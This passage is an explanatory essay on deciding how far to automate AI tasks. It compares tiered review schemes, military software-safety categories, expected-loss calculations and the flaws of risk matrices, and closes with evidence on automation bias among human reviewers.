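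Grab had too many allocations for people to approve each one, but that alone didn't make automation acceptable. If a bad allocation could kill someone, Grab would have had to slow the service down, add another safeguard or drop the idea. "Harm to life" is a rather narrow test for a system that distributes work. One poor match wastes a few minutes of a driver's time, but a model that persistently gave some drivers worse trips would reduce their income. Grab would notice this only if its reviews compared drivers over time.

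Suade Labs sells software that helps financial institutions produce the data and reports their regulators require. It chose human-in-the-loop because interpreting the results takes legal or policy expertise and a wrong recommendation could lead to expensive breaches of regulation. For tuning the model, Suade chose human-over-the-loop, which had more to do with customers' preferences than with risk. The model is normally tuned to produce false alarms rather than miss issues, but some customers prefer the opposite, so people adjust it.

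In Singapore's examples, severity and feasibility determine the level of automation, and probability, the horizontal axis of the matrix, has little effect. Suade's two stated factors don't include the probability of an error, and in the food shop's case probability made no difference. Only Grab lists it among its considerations, and the harm in that case was small anyway.

### When a person is too slow to help

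Feasibility can even reverse the usual advice to give people more control as severity rises. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) matches the loop labels to the time available and the quality of communication. Human approval suits decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. Supervision suits faster actions, as with the car that steers itself. Human-out-of-the-loop may suit a craft that can't communicate regularly with its operator.

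Hobbs and Li's most striking example is a system in American F-16 fighter jets that prevents collisions with the ground. The pilot flies the aircraft, but if a crash is imminent, the system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up. It has final control even though the severity is as high as it could be, because it acts only after the point at which a pilot would have reacted. Hobbs and Li report that the system has been credited with saving 13 pilots since it entered the fleet in 2014. This record shows that the rule "severe harm, therefore human control" fails where the human is the one about to make the mistake. It doesn't show that a learned model would be equally dependable, because the system uses fixed, well-understood rules and no machine learning.

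### How Dayos divided its IT tickets

Singapore's 2026 framework for agents contains a more complete rule. Dayos, the software company that scored its own IT requests on severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review, sorted them into three tiers. IMDA describes them as follows:

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, questions about status | The agent proposes a solution and adjusts it until the user is satisfied; no engineer takes part |
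| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, corrections to how systems exchange data, failed connections between programs | The agent investigates and proposes a fix; a qualified engineer must approve it |
| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Releasing software into live use, security changes, changes to permissions | People do the work; the agent doesn't touch it |

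In Tier 1, the agent records its reasoning and a confidence score for every action, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks (or possibly twice a week, since IMDA writes "biweekly"). In Tier 2, the agent reads logs, queries the connected systems and writes a diagnosis, so the engineer has more information than the proposed fix alone. Dayos will reconsider automating some Tier 3 actions once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have proved effective in live use.

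Dayos calls Tier 1 fully automated, but the employee who asked for help confirms or rejects the agent's proposal. She can easily tell whether her new password works, but she can't reliably judge whether she should have access to the payroll files, and she has no reason to object if the agent grants it by mistake. The audit is therefore the main protection for access requests. An auditor can withdraw the access two weeks later, but the employee may already have seen her colleagues' salaries.

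The tiers improve on a bare matrix by covering every kind of ticket, attaching a concrete procedure to each level and giving people the riskiest work, even though that is only a tenth of the total. But IMDA's account contains no error rates, so readers can't tell from it whether the boundaries are in the right places. Dayos reports that it replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but those figures would be the same if the engineers in Tier 2 approved everything without reading it.

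### Where more autonomy requires more testing

The American military's safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012, amended by the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* in 2023), requires a different method for software because severity and probability aren't enough to assess its risk. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from the record of similar valves, but software is usually written for one application and has no such record. The standard calls the probability of a single software function failing "difficult at best" to determine.

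The standard therefore replaces probability with how much control the software has. Each combination of control and severity gives a number from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most rigorous checking. The loop labels in the second column are approximate, because the "control entity" that steps in or completes a command need not be a person.

| Software control category | Nearest level | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
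|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous:** no chance to detect a fault and intervene safely | Full automation | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Semi-autonomous:** time for an independent safeguard or an operator to act | Augmentation by supervision | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Redundant fault tolerant:** another entity completes each command, and there are independent backups | Augmentation by approval | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
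| **Influential:** software supplies information, but avoiding an accident doesn't depend on the operator acting on it | Human control | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **No safety impact** | None | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At number 1, the developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. At number 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at number 3 they can skip the design analysis too. Number 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and number 5 requires no safety work. If the developers leave out required work, they must record the software's contribution to risk as high for number 1, serious for 2, medium for 3 or low for 4. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

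According to the standard, this table isn't an assessment of risk, although it looks like one. An organisation uses the AI grids to get a level of autonomy from the risk, but here it starts with the autonomy and gets the amount of evidence it needs. The military method wouldn't forbid a hospital from letting its agent book cancer examinations alone, but would set how much checking the hospital has to do before it can claim that the agent is safe. Supervision doesn't reduce the evidence needed where an error could be catastrophic, since the top two rows both give 1.

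This suits a new AI system better in one respect, because the hospital doesn't have to estimate an error rate it doesn't know. But the full analysis is harder to do for AI. A large language model's behaviour comes mostly from billions of learned numbers, so reading its code reveals little about which dates it will get wrong. A buyer may also have no access to the design. The hospital could meet the testing requirement but probably not complete the full analysis, so it should record a high risk.

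*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) also requires stricter controls as an AI agent's autonomy rises. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility and access to other systems. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest tier, where the controls include validation by an outside party. This rule prevents low scores from offsetting a serious danger, but it also puts harmless tools in that tier. For example, an agent that books tables through restaurants' own websites scores 3 for reaching third-party systems, so it is in the same tier as one that moves a company's money.

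### Choosing by expected loss

A hospital that has estimated its error rates can compare levels directly by working out the average cost per case under each one. It needs six quantities:

- *p*, the AI system's error rate
- *L*, the loss when an error takes effect
- *r*, the cost of reviewing one result
- *m*, the share of errors that the reviewer misses
- *h*, the error rate of a person doing the work
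- *w*, the cost of that person's work

The AI system's running cost is small enough to ignore in these examples. Under full automation, every error takes effect, so the average cost per case is *pL*. Under augmentation by approval, the organisation pays for the review and for the errors the reviewer misses, which comes to *r + mpL*. Under human control, it pays for the person's work and errors, which comes to *w + hL*.

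Review is cheaper than full automation when *r + mpL* is less than *pL*, which rearranges to:

**r < (1 − m)pL**

The right-hand side is the loss that a reviewer prevents in an average case. If checking costs more than that, the organisation is better off accepting the errors. Human control is cheaper than review when *w + hL* is less than *r + mpL*, or:

**m > (w − r + hL) / pL**

A person should do the work herself if she would miss too many of the machine's errors when reviewing its output. This depends on her error rate as well as the machine's, and neither Dhar's map nor Singapore's matrix includes hers.

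Srivastava and Sah treat the level of automation as a continuous scale rather than a choice among three arrangements. They add up the direct cost of automation, the cost of oversight and the expected loss at each level. The total is lowest where slightly more automation would add as much to the expected loss as it saves on the other two. Finding that point requires a smooth curve for each cost, which hardly any organisation has, whereas comparing the totals for three arrangements requires only the six numbers.

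### A restaurant booking and a legal brief

The law firm from the beginning can use the formula for its lunch booking and its brief. All the figures are invented:

| | Restaurant booking | Legal brief |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate (*p*) | 2% | 5% |
| Loss per error (*L*) | $40 | $20,000 |
| Cost of review (*r*) | $2 | $150 |
| Errors the reviewer misses (*m*) | 30% | 10% |
| **Full automation** (*pL*) | **$0.80** | **$1,000** |
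| **Augmentation by approval** (*r + mpL*) | **$2.24** | **$250** |
| **Human control** (*w + hL*) | Not estimated | **$800** |

On each booking, the reviewer prevents an average loss of 56 cents but costs $2, so the firm should let the agent book alone. Even a reviewer who caught every error would save only 80 cents. The firm can also skip the estimate for human control, because even a person who never made a mistake would have to make each booking for less than 80 cents to be worth using.

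With the other figures fixed, review would pay for itself only if a wrong booking became much more expensive, costing more than about $143. A mistake in booking a lunch where the firm hopes to win a large client might cost that much, but the partner's assistant could check just that booking.

For the brief, the reviewer costs $150 and prevents an average loss of $900. The figure for human control assumes that a lawyer charges $600 to write the brief herself and makes a serious error in 1% of briefs, which adds an average of $200. Approval is by far the cheapest of the three options. On these numbers, it is also safer than human control, with an expected loss from errors of $100 instead of $200. Srivastava and Sah would therefore place human control off the "efficient frontier". An arrangement is on the frontier if no alternative improves on its total cost or expected loss without being worse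 on the other.

This depends heavily on the assumption that the reviewer misses only 10% of errors. Each extra percentage point adds $10 to the cost of approval, which reaches $800 when she misses 65%. Above that rate, the firm should have her write the brief herself, although checking the machine's draft is still better than filing it unread until she misses 85%.

A better drafting tool would also change the answer. With the other figures unchanged, filing without review would become cheaper once the tool's error rate fell below about 0.83%. By the rule of three, the firm would need about 360 test briefs without a single error to be reasonably confident that the rate was that low. The formula would then favour filing briefs that no lawyer had read, regardless of a lawyer's duties to the court.

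### The hospital's answer

The formula can also compare supervision with approval, since a supervisor costs less per case than an approver but misses more errors. On the hospital's earlier figures, 1% of the agent's bookings go wrong without the patient noticing, and approval stops 80% of these errors while supervision stops 20%. Suppose approval costs $1 per booking, supervision costs 5 cents, and booking by hand costs $3.

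| Average loss from a wrong appointment | Cheapest level |
|---|---|
| Under $25 | Full automation |
| $25 to about $158 | Augmentation by supervision |
| Over about $158 | Augmentation by approval |

Booking by hand is never the best choice because it costs more than approval and leaves more errors. Clerks approving each booking would find 160 mistakes a month, which is worth paying for if a wrong date costs more than $158. For routine check-ups, the hospital might reasonably put that cost at $50 in wasted time and have someone supervise the agent instead. For suspected cancer, almost any defensible figure is above $158, so a clerk should approve each booking.

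The three bands correspond to the three loop labels. Their boundaries come from stated quantities, unlike those in Singapore's short guide, so the hospital can recalculate them if wages rise or the agent improves. It can also see which of its guesses matter. Halving the supervisor's cost would move the first boundary from $25 to $12.50 but would hardly affect the second.

### Sending only some cases to a person

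So far, each task has had one error rate, but a system usually finds some cases much easier than others. Suppose that 90% of the firm's restaurant bookings are routine and the agent gets only 0.5% of them wrong. The other 10% involve large groups or special requests, and it gets 15.5% of those wrong. The overall rate is still 2%. Reviewing an unusual booking costs $2 and prevents an average loss of $4.34, so it is worth doing. If the firm reviews only those, the average cost over all bookings falls from 80 cents to about 57 cents. Reviewing every booking would raise the average to $2.24.

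*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) develops this idea for the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The paper treats automation as a separate choice for each patient's case, with limited human effort divided among the cases the algorithm doesn't handle. It also adds a weight, λ, for organisations that regard a machine's error as worse than a person's, perhaps because it is harder to find and correct. If the only choice is to automate every case or none, a large λ favours leaving them all to people. But if cases can be automated individually and the algorithm makes almost no errors on some of them, even a large λ adds little to the penalty for automating those, and doing so gives doctors more time for the rest.

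The difficulty is recognising the hard cases in advance. A large group is easy to spot from the booking request, but a brief with an invented precedent looks much like any other. Many systems report a confidence score, which helps only while it matches the real error rate. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models how a system's reliability can drift, so that the same confidence score comes with a higher risk of error. The paper assumes that this drift does more damage in riskier tasks, and the formula gives the same result. If the error rate doubles, full automation costs an extra 80 cents per restaurant booking and $1,000 per brief.

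The cost of review can also be harder to estimate than it looks. An hour of a lawyer's time costs the firm what she could have earned from other work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also counts the time during which an error remains undetected and someone is liable for it. An assistant knows within a day whether the restaurant has the booking, but a mistake in a contract may surface only in a dispute years later, when the lawyer who approved it may have left. An estimate of *r* that includes only $150 for an hour of reading is too low for such work.

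### Costs and benefits outside the formula

Automation can have benefits besides savings on labour and errors. The booking agent can find a table at midnight, and a cheap drafting tool may let a client bring a case when they couldn't have paid $600 for the brief. Human work has benefits too, since a junior lawyer who writes briefs learns to recognise a bad one. An organisation can estimate what these benefits are worth at each level and subtract that from the level's cost, but the estimate will be little better than a guess.

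The formula also leaves out errors that reviewers introduce. For example, a tired lawyer may "correct" a citation that was right. If she spoils 1% of the good briefs she reads, the average cost of approval rises by $190, from $250 to $440, which is still the cheapest option for the brief. At about 3%, approval would cost as much as having her write the brief, so a firm that tests its reviewers should give them correct drafts as well as faulty ones.

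An average loss can be modest even when one rare error would be ruinous. If 99 faulty briefs in 100 cost $2,000 each and the other costs about $1.8 million, the average loss is still about $20,000, but a small firm might not survive the expensive one. Such a firm would be sensible to spend more on review than the formula suggests, or to buy insurance. To apply the formula to deaths and serious injuries, an organisation first has to put a price on them, and many people would object to accepting such harm because its average cost is low enough.

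The last omission is who bears the costs. The law firm pays for the review, while the client may bear most of the loss from a bad brief. If only a tenth of the $20,000 loss falls on the firm, the review saves the firm an average of $90 and costs it $150. A firm that counted only its own costs would file the brief unchecked, even though the review saves an average of $900 when the client's losses are included. Dhar's map has the same problem, because reducing liability lowers the cost per error. A law that protected the makers of driverless cars from claims could therefore move the cars towards the machines' side of the frontier even if they injured just as many people.

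## What is lost when risks are sorted into categories

The expected-loss formula requires an organisation to put numbers on its errors. Many managers would rather place a task in a cell marked "low" or "medium" and follow the instruction for that cell. Sorting tasks this way discards information, sometimes so much that a firm pays a reviewer to check the wrong task.

Suppose a firm rates tasks on a four-cell grid, using probability and loss. It measures losses on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is $1,000, the worst loss it expects from these tasks. It counts any probability or loss above 0.5 as high. A task is rated high if its probability and loss are both high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

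| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an error | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Loss per error | 0.49 ($490) | 0.60 ($600) |
| Rating | Low | Medium |
| Expected loss per case | 0.24 ($240) | 0.03 ($30) |

Task A has eight times the expected loss of task B but a lower rating. If the firm automates low-rated tasks and reviews medium-rated ones, it will review B but not A. If each review costs $50 and catches 90% of errors, the firm loses $23 on each case of B it reviews and misses a saving of $166 on each case of A.

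### When the ratings do worse than chance

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that such reversals come from the structure of the matrix and not just from careless scoring. He also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. The remaining pairs aren't all ranked wrongly, since they include pairs in the same cell, which the matrix can't separate. In the four-cell grid above, if probabilities and losses vary evenly and independently, the matrix reverses about 17% of comparisons between a low-rated and a medium-rated task.

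The results are much worse if frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more harmful errors are rarer. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains Cox's example, in which frequency equals a constant, *z*, minus severity. If *z* is 0.75, a task with a severity between 0.25 and 0.5 has a frequency in the same range, so it gets a low rating, and its expected loss is between 0.125 and 0.141. Every other task gets a medium rating but has an expected loss below 0.125. The grid therefore gets every comparison between a low-rated and a medium-rated task wrong, while a coin toss would get half of them right on average.

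Vatanpour and colleagues expect likelihood and severity to be negatively correlated in many, if not most, uses of a risk matrix, because risk management has already made serious hazards rarer. This is plausible for AI too. A firm is likely to test and restrict a contract-drafting tool more than a seating planner. Managers also filter the tasks before anyone scores them. They seldom propose automating work that AI often gets disastrously wrong, and they may already have automated work where errors are rare and trivial. Many of the remaining tasks have either rare, serious errors or frequent, trivial ones.

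The pattern isn't universal, though. In the law firm's invented figures, the brief has both a higher error rate and a larger loss than the restaurant booking. An organisation can check for the pattern by ranking its own tasks by error rate and seeing whether losses fall as error rates rise.

The damage may be smaller in real data than in Cox's example. Vatanpour and colleagues used Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996 to place 12 infections that can contaminate donated blood on a matrix. Frequency and severity were negatively correlated (−0.81), yet the infections with higher ratings did have higher calculated risks. Within the low category, however, those risks ranged from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference. Ratings reversed the order of risks only when the researchers added four hazards generated from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated medium with risks of 0.21 and 0.5,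 well below the risks of some real infections rated low. A sample of 12 infections, with severity scores assigned by judgement, is not enough to show how common reversals are, but it suggests that negative correlation alone doesn't make a matrix useless.

### Rankings that depend on the scoring system

Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel examined 30 papers from the oil and gas industry that promoted risk matrices as best practice. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary of their work in the petroleum industry magazine JPT, reports that most of the papers coloured the cells inconsistently, so that some red cells carried less risk than some yellow ones. Five of the 30 gave the lowest number to the worst risks, while the rest gave it to the mildest, and this choice can change which risk ranks first.

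For example, suppose a firm scores two kinds of error from 1 to 5 on each axis and multiplies the scores:

| | Very frequent, trivial error | Occasional, minor error | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 is worst | 5 × 1 = 5 | 3 × 2 = 6 | The occasional error, with the higher score |
| 1 is worst | 1 × 5 = 5 | 3 × 4 = 12 | The frequent error, with the lower score |

The firm knows no more about either error in the second row than it did in the first. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains that such scores only rank categories, as school grades do, so multiplying them has no defined meaning.

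Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel also found that small changes to the boundaries between categories could greatly change the ranking. This can tempt people to argue about boundaries. In the road vehicle safety standard ISO 26262, one exposure category covers situations that most drivers meet "a few times a year" and the next covers those an average driver meets at least once a month. Krisper points out that moving a borderline hazard down one safety class can halve the development effort. A manager keen to automate a task has a similar reason to argue that a 6% chance of harm is really under 5%.

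The top category causes a different problem because it usually has no upper limit. In an example from JPT, the worst category starts at $20 million, so a $20 million loss falls in the same category as a $50 billion one, roughly what BP lost from the Macondo oil well blowout.

AI risk scales can also give very different risks the same score. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for general-purpose AI, gives an example of a five-point severity scale on which 1 is a mild inconvenience and 5 is a death or a loss of more than $10 million. Likelihood runs from 1, for a chance below 1%, to 5, for a chance above 90%. If a team multiplies the two scores, a 0.9% chance of killing a thousand people and a near-certain mild inconvenience both get a 5.

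### Raters who disagree

Even a well-drawn matrix depends on the judgment of the people who fill it in. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, found that different assessors could give the same hazard in public leisure activities or travel vastly different ratings, and that the ratings still varied widely after long reflection and learning. Ball and Watt traced the differences to beliefs and worldviews that people seldom state. The study didn't cover AI tasks, but two managers could easily disagree in the same way about how much a three-week wait for an examination matters.

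People also interpret the words for likelihood differently. The Australian matrix defines "likely" as 61–90%. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took the word to mean 50% or less, and the lowest estimate was 8%. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found that people on average understood "rare" as a 10% risk, twice the Australian matrix's upper limit of 5%.

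Giving people a table that converts words to numbers only slightly reduces inconsistency in how they interpret the words, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. A team would probably do better to ask each scorer for a percentage and use a spreadsheet to assign the row. This wouldn't resolve disagreements about the percentage, but it would make them visible.

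### Harm that a single case doesn't show

Cox used an older edition of the American military standard to show how small harms can add up, and Krisper retells the example. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, while another spills ten pounds once a week. Both count as frequent, but a one-ounce spill counts as negligible, so the first leak is rated a medium risk and the second a high one. Over a week, the first leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel, more than five times as much as the second.

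AI systems handle so many cases that small harms can add up to a large one. If a chatbot wastes two minutes for each of ten million people, each person is only slightly annoyed, but together they lose about 333,000 hours. A risk matrix can't add these cases up, because no set number of low risks equals a medium one. The international standard on risk assessment techniques lists this among the method's limitations, as Vatanpour and colleagues note. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, recommends separate matrices for risk to individuals and risk to groups. For the chatbot, the group matrix would score the total of 333,000 hours.

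Dividing risks into smaller ones can also hide their total. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of risk methods for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, warns that describing risks in more detail produces a longer list of risks with lower ratings. Suppose a hospital lists 20 independent ways its booking agent could cause major harm in a year, each with a 4% chance. In the Australian matrix, each is "rare" and gets a medium rating. But the chance that at least one happens is about 56%, which is "possible" and gets a high rating.

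Multiplying the risk of one case by the number of cases still misses the chance that they all go wrong together. Suppose 100 hospitals each use a booking agent that has a 1% chance per year of sending out a full day of wrong dates. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more hospitals failing in the same year is less than one in ten million. If all 100 run the same AI model and the fault is in the model, there is a 1% chance that every hospital fails at once. Patients then can't go to a neighbouring hospital for an earlier appointment.

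Each hospital would put its agent in the same cell either way. The expected number of failures is also the same, one hospital per year, so switching from the matrix to the basic formula doesn't fix the problem. Somebody has to score the failure of the shared model as a separate event, with its own severity. The supplier or a regulator is better placed to do this than a single hospital, which may not know who else uses the model.

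### Repairing the grid

Defenders of risk matrices mostly accept these limitations. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, concedes that matrices can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them, but considers them very effective for getting quick results in a workshop. The UK Ministry of Defence, in *Safety Risk Matrices*, values them for directing attention to the most significant issues. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* strongly recommends them, partly because they let a company compare catastrophic risks from AI with its other risks. However, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published study showing that matrices improve risk-management decisions.

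Cox proposed three conditions for a logically sound matrix, which Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, sets out for managers:

- **Weak consistency:** every risk in the top category is larger than every risk in the bottom one.
- **Betweenness:** a small increase in both probability and loss can't move a risk straight from the bottom category to the top.
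- **Consistent colouring:** risks of equal size get the same rating, at least in the top and bottom categories.

Betweenness requires that a tiny change in the scores never move a task directly between low and high risk. No four-cell grid can satisfy this, because its low and high cells touch at the centre. If an organisation automates everything in the low cell and gives everything in the high cell to people, such a change can decide whether a task is automated or left to people. A nine-cell grid has only one valid colouring, in which the left column and bottom row are green (low risk), the top right cell is red (high risk) and the rest are yellow (in between).

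That colouring keeps green and red in the right order, but it also marks some serious risks green. If both axes run evenly from 0 to 1, the bottom row covers every probability up to a third, so a task with a one-in-four chance of the worst possible loss is green. A firm that followed a consistent rule of automating all its green tasks would take that risk.

Logarithmic scales work better for risks that vary this much. Each row might cover probabilities ten times as high as those in the row below, and each column might cover losses ten times as large as those in the column before. The team then adds the row and column numbers instead of multiplying them, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities. Tasks A and B now share the column for losses of $100 to $1,000, but A is a row higher, so the grid ranks them correctly.

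Some tasks can still be ranked in the wrong order because the expected loss can vary a hundredfold within a cell. This can happen when their cells' totals differ by one, but not when the totals differ by two or more.

The labels also matter, because people easily forget that each step on a logarithmic scale is a multiplication. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. In the second, each step meant a fivefold increase. People who saw labels of 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 answered an average of 10.39 of 18 comparison questions correctly, compared with 7.61 for those who saw 1 to 5. The British government used a matrix redesigned along these lines in its 2020 National Risk Register, according to a leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge research group behind the experiments.

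The group using the best version of the matrix scored 11.05, while the group using a short text with the same fivefold labels scored 10.91, so much of the benefit seems to come from the numbers rather than the grid. Participants compared only one or two risks at a time, which may have understated the advantage of a picture. Even the best groups got about seven questions wrong.

Another repair is to show an uncertain estimate as a range instead of a single point. After 300 trials without an error, for example, the hospital should mark every row below 1% on a logarithmic grid. *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* reviews ways to draw this uncertainty. Nijs Jan Duijm's *Recommendations on the Use and Design of Risk Matrices* (2015) goes further by proposing a diagram with continuous scales instead of cells, which avoids sudden jumps at the boundaries.

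### Whether a repaired grid beats a calculation

Krisper would abandon risk matrices. He recommends estimating a plausible range for each quantity, then simulating many combinations to see how often losses exceed a given amount. Few office managers will run a simulation, but they can multiply their low guesses for probability and loss together, then do the same with their high guesses. This takes little more effort than using a properly anchored grid, which requires the same judgements.

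Here is the law firm's calculation with ranges in place of its earlier single figures:

| | Restaurant booking | Legal brief |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate | 1–4% | 3–10% |
| Loss per error | $20–80 | $10,000–50,000 |
| Expected loss | $0.20–3.20 | $300–5,000 |
| Share of errors a reviewer catches | 70% | 90% |
| Loss prevented by review | $0.14–2.24 | $270–4,500 |
| Cost of review | $2 | $150 |

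Review is worth paying for on the brief even with the most optimistic guesses, but on the booking only with nearly the most pessimistic ones. A coloured cell wouldn't show the firm either result, because it doesn't include the cost of review. The calculation is therefore more useful for a single decision about one task, even for a non-specialist. However, no experiment has yet compared the two methods on AI tasks, and Sutherland and colleagues tested only how people read a matrix, not how well they multiply.

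Calculation is less convenient for a hospital with 60 tasks, but a logarithmic grid can narrow the list. The hospital can draw a diagonal line where the expected loss is just high enough to justify the cost of review. For a $2 review that catches 70% of errors, that loss is about $2.86 per case. On cost alone, review is justified for tasks in cells entirely above the line but not for those in cells entirely below it. The hospital then needs to calculate only for tasks in cells that the line crosses. It also needs to score shared failures and harms to large groups separately.

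## How much risk human review removes

The examples assume that the $2 review catches 70% of errors, the lawyer catches 90% of the errors in a brief, and the clerk catches 80% of the wrong appointments. Nobody has measured these rates. The middle of the grid is safe only if *m*, the share of errors that a reviewer misses, is low. In experiments, reviewers have missed from about a quarter to four-fifths of errors.

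### What a reviewer needs

To catch the hospital agent's wrong dates, a clerk needs five things:

- She has time to compare each booking with the doctor's referral.
- She knows enough to see that a suspicious lump can't wait five weeks.
- She can read the referral itself. If the agent took "urgent" for "routine", its summary will repeat the mistake.
- She can refuse a booking without getting into trouble for the delay.
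- Errors turn up often enough that she keeps looking for them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took even a little extra work, or if they already had a favourable view of AI.

A competent reviewer who is under pressure may recognise a poor result and still approve it. Recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) said that AI often did worse work than they could, but that they would often use it anyway. They mostly justified adopting AI by citing its efficiency and the risk of falling behind competitors.

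### Better than the person or better than the machine

Studies compare people who use AI with people working alone or, far less often, with the AI working alone. An organisation needs the first comparison to choose between augmentation and human control, and the second to choose between augmentation and full automation.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people, AI and the two together. Its update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI and draws on 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Both use Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two groups' average performance in standard deviations.

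| Person and AI together, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, people did better with AI's help than without it, but giving the whole task to whichever of the two was stronger would have produced better results. The 2026 figure of −0.35 comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents did the searching and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

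The averages hide a sharp split. In the 2024 data, when people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (+0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, in which the AI was equally accurate:

| | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Identifying birds |
|---|---|---|
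| Person alone | 55% correct | 81% correct |
| AI alone | 73% correct | 73% correct |
| Together | 69% correct | 90% correct |
| Errors left for every 100 the AI makes alone | 115 | 37 |

The last row, calculated from the accuracy figures, shows the net effect of involving a person. For birds, people removed nearly two-thirds of the errors. For hotel reviews, they introduced more errors than they removed, so paying them would have added cost and made the results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it.

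Doctors can also fail to benefit from a strong system. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those who had access to a large language model scored 76% and those who didn't scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

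These results weaken the case for routine approval where the AI is clearly better than the reviewer, but they don't settle it, because average accuracy counts every error equally. A clerk who wrongly rejects ten good dates for routine check-ups but stops one disastrous delay for a cancer patient has made the bookings less accurate and the hospital safer. To find out whether review reduces risk, an organisation has to weight errors by their severity.

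### What people do when the machine is wrong

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls commission and omission. A lawyer makes an error of commission if she accepts a precedent that the drafting tool invented. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a problem because the tool didn't flag it.

A mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues shows how strong the bias can be. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

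| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. By the law firm's figures, a lawyer who misses more than 65% of a draft's errors should write the brief herself. If lawyers performed like these radiologists, only the very experienced ones should review drafts. But the researchers simulated the AI product and chose which suggestions would be wrong, so hospitals can't assume the same error rates in daily practice.

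*Black Box Warning* reports that clinicians did better in another study, accepting wrong automated diagnoses of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. The difference between a quarter and four-fifths is large enough to change which level of automation is cheapest, so borrowing a value of *m* from another study is risky.

Trained reviewers can still be misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning,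 compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, the physicians lost about 28 points on each. The trial shows how much wrong advice harms the performance of people who have learned to expect it, but it had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better on their own.

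*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) did include people without AI. Participants solved reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, and some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set to give either right or wrong answers. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people without the chatbot got about 46% right, compared with 71% for those whose chatbot was right and 31% for those whose chatbot was wrong. In the first study, people who consulted the chatbot followed its right answers over 90% of the time and its wrong answers about 80% of the time.

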